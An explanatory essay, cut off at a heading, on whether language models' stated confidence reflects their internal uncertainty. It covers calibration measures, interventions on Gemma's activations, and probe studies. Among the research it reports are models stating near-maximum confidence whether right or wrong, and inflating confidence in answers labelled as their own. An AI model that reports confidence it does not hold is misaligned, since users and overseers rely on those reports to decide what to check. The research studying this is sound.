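# Is a language model's stated confidence a faithful report of its internal uncertainty?

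## Five ways to read a model's uncertainty, and what faithful means

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When asked how sure it is of an answer, it usually gives a number or a phrase, such as "90%" or "very likely". This is its stated confidence. People use it to decide which answers to check, and software uses it to decide which questions to pass to a human. How well it serves these purposes depends on where it comes from. It may report a quantity inside the model that tracks how likely the answer is to be right. It may imitate the way people talk about being sure, which is common in the training data. Or it may reflect how likely the model is to stick with its answer. There is evidence for each of these, and none of it depends on whether language models are conscious.

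### One question, five readings

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) put multiple-choice questions to four models, including Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internals anyone can download. One of their example questions is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The options are Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate, and the second counts as correct. The researchers took four kinds of reading from Gemma on questions like this one, and a fifth is easy to add. They published results over many questions, so the single-question figures that follow are only illustrations.

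The first way is to read the model's stated confidence. After Gemma had answered, the researchers showed it the question, the options and its own answer, and asked it to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" (a 0 to 10% probability of being right) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Other researchers ask for a percentage or a score out of ten. This reading requires only text, so anyone with a chat window can collect it. Hedges such as "might" and "I think" are also stated confidence, but they may not change with the numbers, so *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) treats the two separately.

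The answer probability sits one step further in. Before producing each token, a model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token it could produce next. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score, which makes everything positive, and divides by the total, which makes everything sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

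Suppose the scores for options 1 to 4 are 1, 3, 2 and 0. Softmax gives 9%, 64%, 24% and 3%, so the answer probability for Sugeno, option 2, is 64%. Researchers often divide the scores by a constant, the temperature, before this step. With a temperature of 2, Sugeno gets 46%, and the order of the options doesn't change. Kumaran and colleagues used a separate set of 1,000 questions to find the temperature at which the probabilities best matched accuracy. It was 5.1 for Gemma and 4.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, so both models' raw probabilities were far too extreme.

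This reading requires an interface that returns probabilities, which not every company offers. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) pointed out in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* that neither GPT-4 nor Anthropic's Claude provided them as of November 2023. The reading is also cleanest when the answer is a single token, because in a longer answer the probabilities partly measure how well each word follows the last. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though each word fits its neighbours.

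Agreement across samples avoids some of that trouble. To measure it, a researcher removes the answer options, asks the model the question ten times with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and counts how many replies give the same answer. If seven of the ten replies name Sugeno, agreement is 0.7. Because replies can be worded differently but mean the same thing, someone has to decide which ones match. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) drew ten samples per question and used another language model to do this. Semantic entropy, a refinement, measures how widely the replies spread over different meanings. Measuring agreement requires only the model's text, but it takes ten times as much compute as one answer. For a one-token answer, agreement approaches the unscaled answer probability as the number of samples grows. The two differ when there are many ways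 to word the same answer.

The fourth reading is the model's choice to answer or abstain. Kumaran and colleagues asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. Gemma abstained on 27% of the questions and GPT-4o on 57%. GPT-4o's abstentions were somewhat informative, since its accuracy rose from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those it still answered. But the choice depends on the model's threshold for answering as well as its confidence. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its answer probability, after temperature scaling, was about 77%; for Gemma, the figure was about 38%. At 60%, then, Gemma would mostly answer and GPT-4o would mostly abstain, and someone who saw only those choices could easily conclude that GPT-4o was less confident.

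The fifth reading comes from a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity from the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes for every token at every layer. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a probe to Gemma's activations at the last token before the answer. It accounted for 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in answer probability. A probe's designer chooses what it is trained to predict, so its output is no more neutral than the other four readings.

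The readings agree only weakly. In all four models, stated confidence and answer probability correlated at about 0.3 to 0.4, so either one accounts for at most about a sixth of the variation in the other.

### Calibrated, discriminating, faithful

When people call a confidence number "good" they may mean that it is calibrated, that it discriminates, or that it is faithful. A number can have any one of these properties without the others. Take a model that answers ten questions, gets seven right, and states its confidence like this:

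| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% |

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy over many answers: of the answers given 70%, about 70% should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Here that gives

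$$\mathrm{ECE} = \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.80-0.90| + \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.60-0.80| = 0.15$$

so the model's confidence is off by 15 percentage points on average. Zero would be perfect.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. It is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With seven right answers and three wrong ones, there are 21 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 8 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 3, AUROC is (8 + 5) / 21, or 0.62.

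If the model instead gives 70% to all ten answers, its ECE drops to zero because it is right 70% of the time. But all 21 pairs are now ties, so AUROC falls to 0.5, and a reader can't use the stated confidence to judge which answers are more likely to be right. If we keep the two groups but relabel 90% as 80% and 80% as 60%, ECE is again zero, while AUROC stays at 0.62 because the order has not changed. Poor calibration is therefore fairly easy to repair from outside the model, given a batch of questions with known answers, but poor discrimination is harder to repair.

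The constant reporter occurs in practice. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 93.6% of a set of grade-school maths problems right and gave 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was low, at 0.064, but its confidence did not distinguish any of its mistakes from its correct answers.

ECE depends on how researchers draw the bins, and some square the gaps, so values from different papers are not always comparable. AUROC can vary considerably with the set of questions. It also depends on how well the model performs the task, which a measure called meta-d′ tries to correct for. Kumaran and colleagues report two values for Gemma's answer probability, 0.81 when describing its calibration and 0.62 when comparing it with a probe for correctness, which scored 0.59.

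Calibration and discrimination both compare confidence with the truth. Faithfulness is a match between the model's report and the internal state it is meant to describe. Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call a response faithful if how firmly it words each claim matches the model's own confidence in that claim. A model that is sure Barack Obama is a politician but unsure of his birth year should state the occupation flatly and hedge the year. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) adopts this definition and notes that a model's output must match the external world to be free of factual error but need only match the model to be faithful.

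In the ten-answer example, if some internal estimate was 90% for the first group and 80% for the second, the stated numbers are faithful because they match it exactly. They are still 15 points too high because the estimate itself is too high. If the internal estimate was instead 80% for the first group and 60% for the second, and the model stated 70% every time, the report is perfectly calibrated but unfaithful. It also omits information the model had. An overseer would want to fix the estimate in the first case and the reporting in the second.

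Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that a model could become calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person, without having anything like that person's beliefs. Calibration alone therefore can't prove faithfulness. Testing for faithfulness requires a second, independent measure of the internal state, and the candidates are the other signals already described, which disagree with each other. Yona and colleagues use how much a model would contradict itself if it answered again. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, use answer probability where the task has fixed options, but they decline to call it the true uncertainty. They also test separately whether stated and internal confidence rise and fall together and whether they are close in value. A model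 that always reports ten points above its internal estimate passes the first test but fails the second.

A finding of "unfaithful" therefore always depends on which internal signal the researcher chose. A stated confidence that differs from the probability the model assigns to its answer may reflect no internal signal, or it may accurately reflect a different one.

### Three early experiments

As far as Lin and colleagues knew, their 2022 experiment was the first to get a language model to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic examples. Arithmetic suited the purpose because GPT-3 and people struggle with it in very different ways, so copying human expressions of doubt would not help. Each example paired a question and GPT-3's answer with a confidence label based on the share of questions of that type that GPT-3 got right.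 In one version the labels were the names john, sam, matt, dan and tom, which worked slightly better than an ordered scale from "lowest" to "highest".

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on addition and subtraction and tested it on other problems. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below some limit, the stated numbers had a mean squared error of 22.0 (in percentage terms), against 37.4 for the answer probability. On multiplication and division, the stated numbers did worse, with an error of 15.5 against 10.4. Lin and colleagues took the results as tentative evidence that GPT-3 had learned to express uncertainty it already had. But the labels were averages over a type of question, so the training rewarded knowing which types are hard. A simple regression on surface features, such as the number of digits, did clearly worse than the model on multiplication and division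 but almost matched it on the questions with several answers. The experiment showed that training can attach useful numbers to answers, but it is at best suggestive evidence that those numbers report an internal state.

By 2023 most people were using chat models trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between replies shape the model. Researchers suspected that this training made the answer probabilities less well calibrated, since it pushes a model towards the preferred answer and away from matching how often each answer is right. Tian and colleagues found that in such models the stated confidence was often better calibrated than the probabilities, which they estimated from agreement across ten samples because nothing better was available for the closed models. On trivia questions GPT-4's ECE was 0.078 for its probabilities and 0.024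 for its stated confidence. But on science questions Claude 1's stated confidence was worse than its probabilities (0.265 against 0.216), and results for Meta's Llama 2 were mixed. The improvement was also mainly in calibration. On the same trivia questions, a score for how well confidence picks out the answers worth keeping was slightly higher for GPT-4's samples (0.950) than for its stated confidence (0.937).

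Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results at about the same time. Across five models and eight datasets, stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, and they suggested that the models might be imitating how people express confidence. GPT-4 did best, with an average ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.52 and 0.51 for GPT-3. For GPT-3.5, using agreement across five samples instead of the stated number raised average AUROC from 0.56 to 0.73.

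The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Stated confidence can be more accurate than a badly calibrated alternative and still be too high, and one study tested factual recall while the other tested mostly reasoning. One problem with stated confidence is that it is coarse. Shrivastava and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of its answers, so stated confidence can't rank those answers against each other. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, still state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, even though their token probabilities separate right from wrong answers substantially better.

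Five views of the stated number have grown out of this work, and they overlap in places.

- Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, argue that a model evaluates its answer while producing it, stores the result, and reads it out when someone asks.
- On a second view the number is a learned way of speaking, through which, as Zhang and colleagues put it, internal confidence reaches the user only as if down a lossy channel.
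- Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, takes the number to show how ready the model is to commit to its answer.
- Others hold that the distribution of a model's answers is better evidence of its uncertainty than anything it states about them.
- The most sceptical view is that a model has no single internal uncertainty, in which case a stated number has no one thing to be faithful to.

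## The view that the stated number reports a judgement the model has already made

A stated confidence could be a real self-evaluation even if the model worked it out only when asked. The case for calling it one is stronger if the evaluation existed before the request, because then the request can't have produced it. Kumaran and colleagues investigated which happens. On the "just-in-time" hypothesis, the model computes no confidence while answering and works out a number from the question and answer when asked. On the "cached retrieval" hypothesis, it evaluates each answer as it produces it, stores the result in its activations, and retrieves it on request.

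The way language models process text makes it possible to tell the two apart. Each token passes through a stack of layers (62 in Gemma 3 27B), and each layer updates the token's activations. One step in each layer, called attention, brings in information only from earlier tokens. So the activations at any token can't depend on anything later in the text.

Kumaran and colleagues collected Gemma's answers to trivia questions and then put each question and answer into a new prompt. They began the prompt by telling the model that it would see a question and an answer it had previously given. They put a newline after the answer, followed by the request for a rating, the ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a last line ending in "Confidence:", where Gemma gave its label. The newline just after the answer is the important token because nothing before it mentions confidence, so if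 an evaluation is already present there, the request didn't cause it.

Gemma answered 77% of 7,858 questions correctly, and its stated confidence was good enough to be worth explaining, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

### First-order and second-order confidence

A separate question is what the model evaluates, and here Kumaran and colleagues borrow a distinction from decision neuroscience. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, describe a person judging whether something is moving left or right. Let *d* be −1 for left and 1 for right. The person receives a noisy sample of evidence, $X_{act}$, from a normal distribution with mean *d* and variance σ², and answers "right" if the sample is above zero. In a first-order model, confidence comes from that same sample. If both directions are equally common, the probability that the answer is correct is

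$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2|X_{act}|/\sigma^2}}$$

With σ = 1 and a sample of 0.5, the person answers "right" with 73% confidence. The formula never gives less than 50%, because any evidence that made "left" look more likely than "right" would have produced the answer "left", so a first-order system can be unsure but can't conclude that it chose wrongly.

People notice their own mistakes, often very quickly, so their confidence must sometimes draw on something else. It may draw on evidence that arrives after the answer. If a second sample of −1.5 arrives, the total becomes −1, and the probability that "right" was correct drops to 12%. Fleming and Daw call this a postdecisional model. In their second-order model, confidence draws on a separate sample, $X_{conf}$, that is correlated with the first but not identical. The person combines this sample with the action taken and with beliefs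 about how noisy and how strongly correlated the two samples are, much as one would judge someone else's answer. If the two samples are always identical, the second-order model reduces to the first-order one.

Both the postdecisional and the second-order model allow for error detection, but only the second-order model predicts that a person's own action should inform their confidence. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* supports this prediction with two experiments in which people were better at judging their accuracy when they had information about their own action.

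The first-order account is that a language model's stated confidence reports the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. The second-order account is that it reports the model's evaluation of how well the finished answer fits the question. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. A person may fail to recall a name and still recognise that the one they came up with is wrong.

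However, the 50% floor doesn't apply to open questions. A purely first-order system whose most probable answer has a probability of 30% can correctly report that this answer is probably wrong. Low confidence, or even an admission of error, is therefore weak evidence for a second-order process. Better evidence would be stated confidence that contains information the answer probabilities lack.

### Changing the activations

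Kumaran and colleagues used five interventions, starting with steering, to find where the network represents confidence. They averaged Gemma's activations over 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average over 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the resulting direction didn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They then added the direction, or its reverse, at one token and one layer at a time. Under the on-demand hypothesis, the newline holds information about the answer but nothing specific to confidence, so steering there should have no effect. Under the stored hypothesis, steering at the newline should change the rating, and should do so at earlier layers than steering at the final colon. Steering at the newline raised and lowered the ratings, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers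 30 to 35, and steering at the token right after the newline had no effect.

For patching, they first hid the answer by replacing the input to each of its tokens with an average over other trials, which lowered Gemma's rating to the lowest label. They then restored the original activations at a single token and layer. If the newline holds a stored evaluation, restoring it should recover some of the lost confidence even though the answer is still hidden. The on-demand hypothesis predicts no such recovery. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the neighbouring token. Restoring the final colon recovered nearly all of it, but only in late layers, where the colon's activations lead almost directly to the output.

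Noising tests whether a token is necessary. The researchers left the answer unchanged and replaced the newline's activations with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This partly disrupted the ratings, whereas the on-demand hypothesis predicts no disruption. The effect was again largest at layer 25, and replacing the next token's activations in the same way had no effect.

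These three results could also arise if the newline held only a summary of the answer's content and any interference with it disrupted the rating. To test this, the researchers swapped the newline's activations between questions of similar length. If this explanation were right, activations from another question should cause the same disruption whatever that question's rating had been. But activations from low-confidence questions lowered the ratings of high-confidence ones, and activations from high-confidence questions raised the ratings of low-confidence ones. Both effects were larger than those of swaps between questions with similar ratings. This is probably the most persuasive of the five results, since the recipient's question and answer stayed the same and only the donor's confidence differed.

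The last intervention blocked attention between chosen tokens. If the model computes its confidence only at the final colon, blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer should severely disrupt the ratings. It changed about 10% of them, no more than blocking attention to the control token did. If the model has already stored its confidence at the newline, blocking the colon's attention to the newline should disrupt the ratings, but at first this had no effect either. The full prompt has more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the colon, and the researchers suspected that the information was passing through them. With a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the colon's attention to the newline changed about 21% of ratings, with the effect peaking in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20%, in layers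 22 to 28. This order is consistent with information moving from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

The main pattern held when the researchers asked Gemma for a number from 0 to 100, when they gave it maths problems, and when they tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, although steering had weaker effects in Qwen. They also tested Magistral Small 24B, a model from the French company Mistral that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Patching and swapping at the newline worked in Magistral, but noising had no effect. This may be because the model could still get information about confidence from its written reasoning. Probes showed that this information built up along the reasoning and was about as easy to read at its last token as at the newline.

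### What the answer probabilities leave out

To find out what the newline holds, Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict Gemma's stated confidence from six summaries of its answer probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance across the answer's tokens, and the values for the first and last token (all on a logarithmic scale). Together these explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The researchers then added the newline's activations to the regression and took the difference:

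$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{probabilities}} = 0.48 - 0.10 = 0.38$$

At layer 40, where the effect was largest, the newline explained a further 38% of the variation. The same interventions did not change the ratings when applied at the token just before the answer, whose activations directly produce the answer's first token. If confidence were a readout of the signal that generated the answer, these interventions should have changed the ratings too.

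The results are a little different for multiple-choice questions. In their abstention experiments, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's activations just before the answer explained 27% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what the answer probability explained. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, the activations explained almost nothing. A natural reading is that the model starts evaluating once it has a candidate answer. That would explain the difference, because multiple-choice questions supply candidates, while open questions require the model to write one first.

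Kumaran and colleagues tested the second-order account more directly in their study of error detection. They showed Gemma its own trivia answers, asked whether each was right, and then asked for a second answer. Among the wrong answers, the original answer probabilities did not predict which ones Gemma would flag (AUROC 0.48), but its earlier stated confidence did (0.74), as did a probe on the newline (0.96). When Gemma flagged a wrong answer, it changed the answer 97% of the time, and overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma always chose the most probable next token, so the improvement can't have come from random sampling.

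When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the probe also modestly predicted whether the new answer would be right (AUROC 0.61). Stated confidence was close to chance (0.52). If the newline does hold a self-evaluation, the stated number reflects only part of it.

This argument assumes that token probabilities are a good measure of the first-order signal, but they are an imperfect one for free text. A model that is certain of an answer but could word it in several ways gives each wording a low probability, so a measure that added up the different wordings might explain more than 10%. The error study partly addresses this problem. It included a probe's estimate of how reliably Gemma could retrieve the answer to each question, and the newline still added information about whether Gemma would change its answer and whether the change would succeed.

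### How much the experiments support

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects "automatic, sophisticated self-evaluation". There is good evidence that the confidence rating has an internal cause that exists before the model is asked for a rating, but weaker evidence about how much of the rating that cause explains.

Patching the newline recovered only about a quarter of the lost confidence. The researchers expected a partial result because hiding the answer still affected every other token, and they describe stored retrieval as the dominant route but not the only one. The blocking results on the full prompt give some idea of the other routes. Preventing all later tokens from attending to the newline changed 20% of ratings, while preventing them from attending to any of the answer changed 70%. The figure fell to 40% when the newline alone kept its access to the answer.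 In the error study, disabling the newline had no effect unless the researchers also disabled the answer's last token, which carries much of the same information. This redundancy doesn't weaken the claim about timing, because that token also comes before the request.

A bigger gap is that the model could do some evaluation on demand, while processing the instructions between the newline and the final colon. Those tokens come after the request for a rating, and they can still attend to the question and answer when the colon can't. The short prompt leaves much less room for this and gave the same null result, which is some support for the view. But as the researchers acknowledge, blocking attention also misses information that moved between tokens at earlier layers, so it can't fully exclude a later contribution.

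"Automatic" also needs qualifying, because in the main experiments Gemma was reading an answer labelled as its own rather than writing one. The activations at the newline would be the same in both cases if the preceding text were identical, but the prompt that originally collected the answers began with the confidence instructions, so the text differed. Gemma's ratings of the same answers under the two prompts correlated at 0.63, which leaves 60% of the variation unshared. A line announcing an earlier answer may also encourage the model to assess that answer, and to do so generously. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models give higher confidence to an answer presented as their own than to one presented by the user.

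The prompts in the main runs also instructed the model not to reason before giving its rating. Magistral reasoned about the question, but it too had to rate its answer without reasoning about the rating. The experiments therefore don't cover a model that writes a paragraph about its doubts before giving a number. In that case, the paragraph may shape the number more than anything stored at the newline.

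Even if a model has stored an evaluation of its answer, that evaluation can be wrong. In the error study, Gemma confirmed 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the source of such errors in two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. They replaced confident wrong answers with the correct ones and traced which parts of the network had kept confidence high. A small set of components in the middle and late layers was mostly responsible, and at least 80% of the top ten were the same across different sets of questions. These components responded to whatever answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was right.

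Zhao and colleagues intervened at the final token, where the model produces its rating, so their result doesn't rule out a stored evaluation earlier in the text. The model could store a fairly informative judgement and then add a large upward bias when reporting it. Something like this seems to happen in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes probes that reach AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions for which stated confidence is near chance. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, trace much of the overconfidence they studied to models failing to take their own answers into account. That is hard to reconcile with Gemma's ratings, which often changed when its access to the answer was blocked. The stored route may be stronger in some models than in others.

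It is also unclear whether the newline has any special role in confidence. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that models store information about a passage's emotional tone at commas and full stops, and that later processing can rely on these tokens as much as on the emotional words. The newline may similarly hold a general summary that includes confidence among many other things.

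A confidence signal can be "stored" without the model preparing it for a future report. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) separates "pre-caching", in which a model computes something now because later tokens will need it, from "breadcrumbs", in which features that help with the next token are also useful later. It found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2 and more in larger ones. In Gemma 2, an earlier relative of the model tested here, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that pre-cached features contributed less to predicting later tokens than features that directly helped predict the next token. A confidence signal that was only a by-product would still predate the request and cause the later rating.

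It is harder to tell what the signal represents. The swaps show that it changes the rating, and the regressions show that it contains information beyond the token probabilities, but neither shows that it estimates whether the answer is true. It could instead track how plausible the answer looks or how familiar the subject is. Kumaran later found that the same state predicts whether the model will keep its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

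## The view that the stated number is a learned way of speaking

Gemma's ratings seem to have a cause inside the model that exists before anyone asks for a rating, but they could still be mostly habit. On this view, a model learns what confident and hesitant answers look like from its training text, and then from people's preferences between replies. When someone asks for a number, the model produces one that fits the conversation, and its own estimate of being right, if it has one, has little influence on that number. Xiong and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023.

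If the view is right, stated confidence should follow answer probability only loosely from one answer to the next. It should also change when parts of the prompt irrelevant to the answer change.

### Agreement on single answers

Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with answer probability in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Nearly all had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. On eight classification tasks, ranging from grammar judgements to general knowledge, each model chose one of the listed options and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers computed the answer probability from the output layer's scores for the options. They then correlated it with stated confidence across questions for each combination of task, model and prompt.

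The average question-level correlation was 0.135, which means that either signal accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. Averaging each signal over all the questions in each combination first gives a higher correlation of 0.48 across combinations, but much of that comes from a difference between two kinds of model. Instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, score higher on both signals than base models, which have only learned to predict text. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation between the averages was about zero. Someone deciding whether to check a particular answer needs the question-level figure.

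Instruction tuning made stated confidence less calibrated, raising its expected calibration error from 0.191 in base models to 0.287 in instruction-tuned ones. The question-level correlation between stated confidence and answer probability was slightly higher after tuning (0.172 against 0.118), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Instruction tuning therefore seems to raise the confidence that models state without much changing how it correlates with answer probability.

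Asking for a rating might itself change the answer probabilities. Zhang and colleagues reran the tasks without the request. In instruction-tuned models, the average answer probability was 0.875 with the request and 0.881 without it, and neither this average nor any other measure changed significantly. In base models, the request lowered the average from 0.62 to between 0.57 and 0.60, depending on the prompt, and accuracy stayed the same. Comparing averages could miss changes that cancel out across questions, but a large disturbance looks unlikely.

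I would not read 0.135 as a general constant, however.

For the Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between stated confidence and answer probability averaged 0.34, close to the 0.3 to 0.4 that Kumaran and colleagues found in their multiple-choice experiments. Part of this weakness comes from the answer probabilities, which bunch near 1 in instruction-tuned models and so leave little variation to correlate with stated confidence. On open questions, Zhang and colleagues used semantic entropy as the internal measure. For ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, its correlation with stated confidence averaged about 0.40 on trivia but only 0.08 on questions about a passage. These figures may be too low, because the prompts included example answers with random confidence scores, and a model could easily learn from them that the scores are arbitrary.

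### Why scores near the top carry little information

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, in which many different internal states produce the same score. Suppose a model's internal confidence in four answers is 55%, 70%, 85% and 97%, and it rates all four 9 out of 10. A reader can't tell from the ratings which answers the model was more confident in. If a model gives 9 to half its answers and 10 to the other half, information theory limits its ratings to conveying at most one bit per answer. If it gives 9 to 90% of its answers and 10 to the rest, the limit is less than half a bit, however much information its activations contain.

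The data fit this account. Across 363 combinations of task, model and prompt, the correlation between stated confidence and answer probability tended to be higher where the stated scores were more spread out. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.23 to 0.71 in the 14-billion-parameter base models, and the average correlation for the two versions fell from 0.34 to 0.22. Spread is necessary for a high correlation but doesn't guarantee one, since random scores would also be widely spread. In these data, more spread also went with a larger numerical difference between stated confidence and answer probability.

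Even coarse confidence scores can be somewhat useful. Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and combined them by voting. A plain majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by a stated score from 0 to 10 raised this to 78.3%. Part of the gain may come from the change of prompt, since the prompt for the plain vote didn't ask for confidence, but the result is hard to explain if the scores carry no information.

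The better evidence for habit comes from Zhang and colleagues, who put a short remark before the task they gave to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Praise such as "Your last answer was perfect" raised the average confidence rating from 8.43 to 8.81 and cut the correlation between the ratings and answer probability from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism also raised the average rating, to 8.61, and irrelevant remarks raised it to 8.65. The ratings therefore moved for reasons unrelated to the answer. The models were not simply imitating a human reaction, though, because a person told that their last answer was wrong would normally become less sure. Telling the models to make their ratings reflect their softmax probabilities had no significant effect.

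### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, make the stronger claim that the model has a good estimate of its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. In one prompt, they asked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B only to solve a problem. In another, they asked each model to rate its chance of solving the problem, without actually solving it.

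To measure accuracy, the researchers had the model answer each question 50 times and counted how often it was right. They then trained a probe to predict this share from the activations at the last token of the answer-only prompt, before the model had written anything. In Qwen, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.80. A second probe, trained on activations from the rating prompt, predicted stated confidence even better.

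Miao and Ungar then compare the directions of the accuracy probe and the stated-confidence probe. An activation at one layer of Qwen2.5 7B is a list of 3,584 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction, and the probe's reading changes when the point moves along that direction but not when it moves at right angles to it. Cosine similarity compares two directions, and is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity between the two probes was below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents "how likely am I to be correct" separately from "how confident do I say I am".

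The cosine similarity of 0.04 is weak evidence on its own, because almost any two directions with no special reason to line up should be nearly perpendicular. In *d* dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. For 3,584 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.017, so about 95% of random pairs have a cosine similarity within 0.033 of zero.

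Perpendicular probes can also give closely related readings. If the activations have covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together, the correlation between the readings of probes with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ is

$$\rho = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

The correlation between two probes' readings equals the cosine similarity of their weights only when all the numbers in the list vary equally and independently. If two of those numbers vary equally and correlate at 0.9, and one probe reads only the first while the other reads only the second, the probes are perpendicular but their readings correlate at 0.9. The weights also depend on the fitting method, which here penalised large weights, and on the training data, which came from two different prompts.

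Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this objection and ran further tests on matched activations. They found ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 for random sets of the same size, so the two sets are about as unrelated as random ones. They also removed each set and measured how well a probe could still predict the other quantity. A probe for stated confidence kept 96 to 99% of its explanatory power without the accuracy directions, while a probe for accuracy kept 72 to 96% without the stated-confidence directions. These results are much better evidence of separation than the angle between two probes, although the drop to 72% leaves room for some overlap.

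The separation may mostly restate what the models do. If stated confidence barely follows accuracy across questions, probes trained to predict the two will pick up different things. The new finding is that a probe can predict accuracy from the activations at all, but that doesn't establish that the model has an estimate of its own. The probe was trained with correctness labels on thousands of activation values, taken before the model had answered. It may have learned to recognise hard questions, much as a regression on the number of digits did fairly well in Lin and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. The natural comparison would be a predictor trained only on the wording of the questions.

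Miao and Ungar also report that the relation turns negative when the prompt asks for an answer and a rating together. Here they subtracted the average activations for low stated confidence from those for high, and did the same for accuracy. The cosine similarity between the two differences reached +0.26 with the rating-only prompt but fell to −0.63 with the joint prompt. The negative value would mean that the model's activations move away from "likely to be right" as its stated confidence rises. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model wrongly treats the effort of working on a hard problem as a sign that it is succeeding.

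The name is misleading because the joint prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the researchers took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Being told to solve the problem may still change how the model processes the question. A similarity of −0.63 is far outside the range for random directions, but a few very large activations can dominate averages like these and push the similarity far in either direction. A more direct test would be to check whether the model gives higher ratings to the questions it gets wrong.

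### A built-in push towards high confidence

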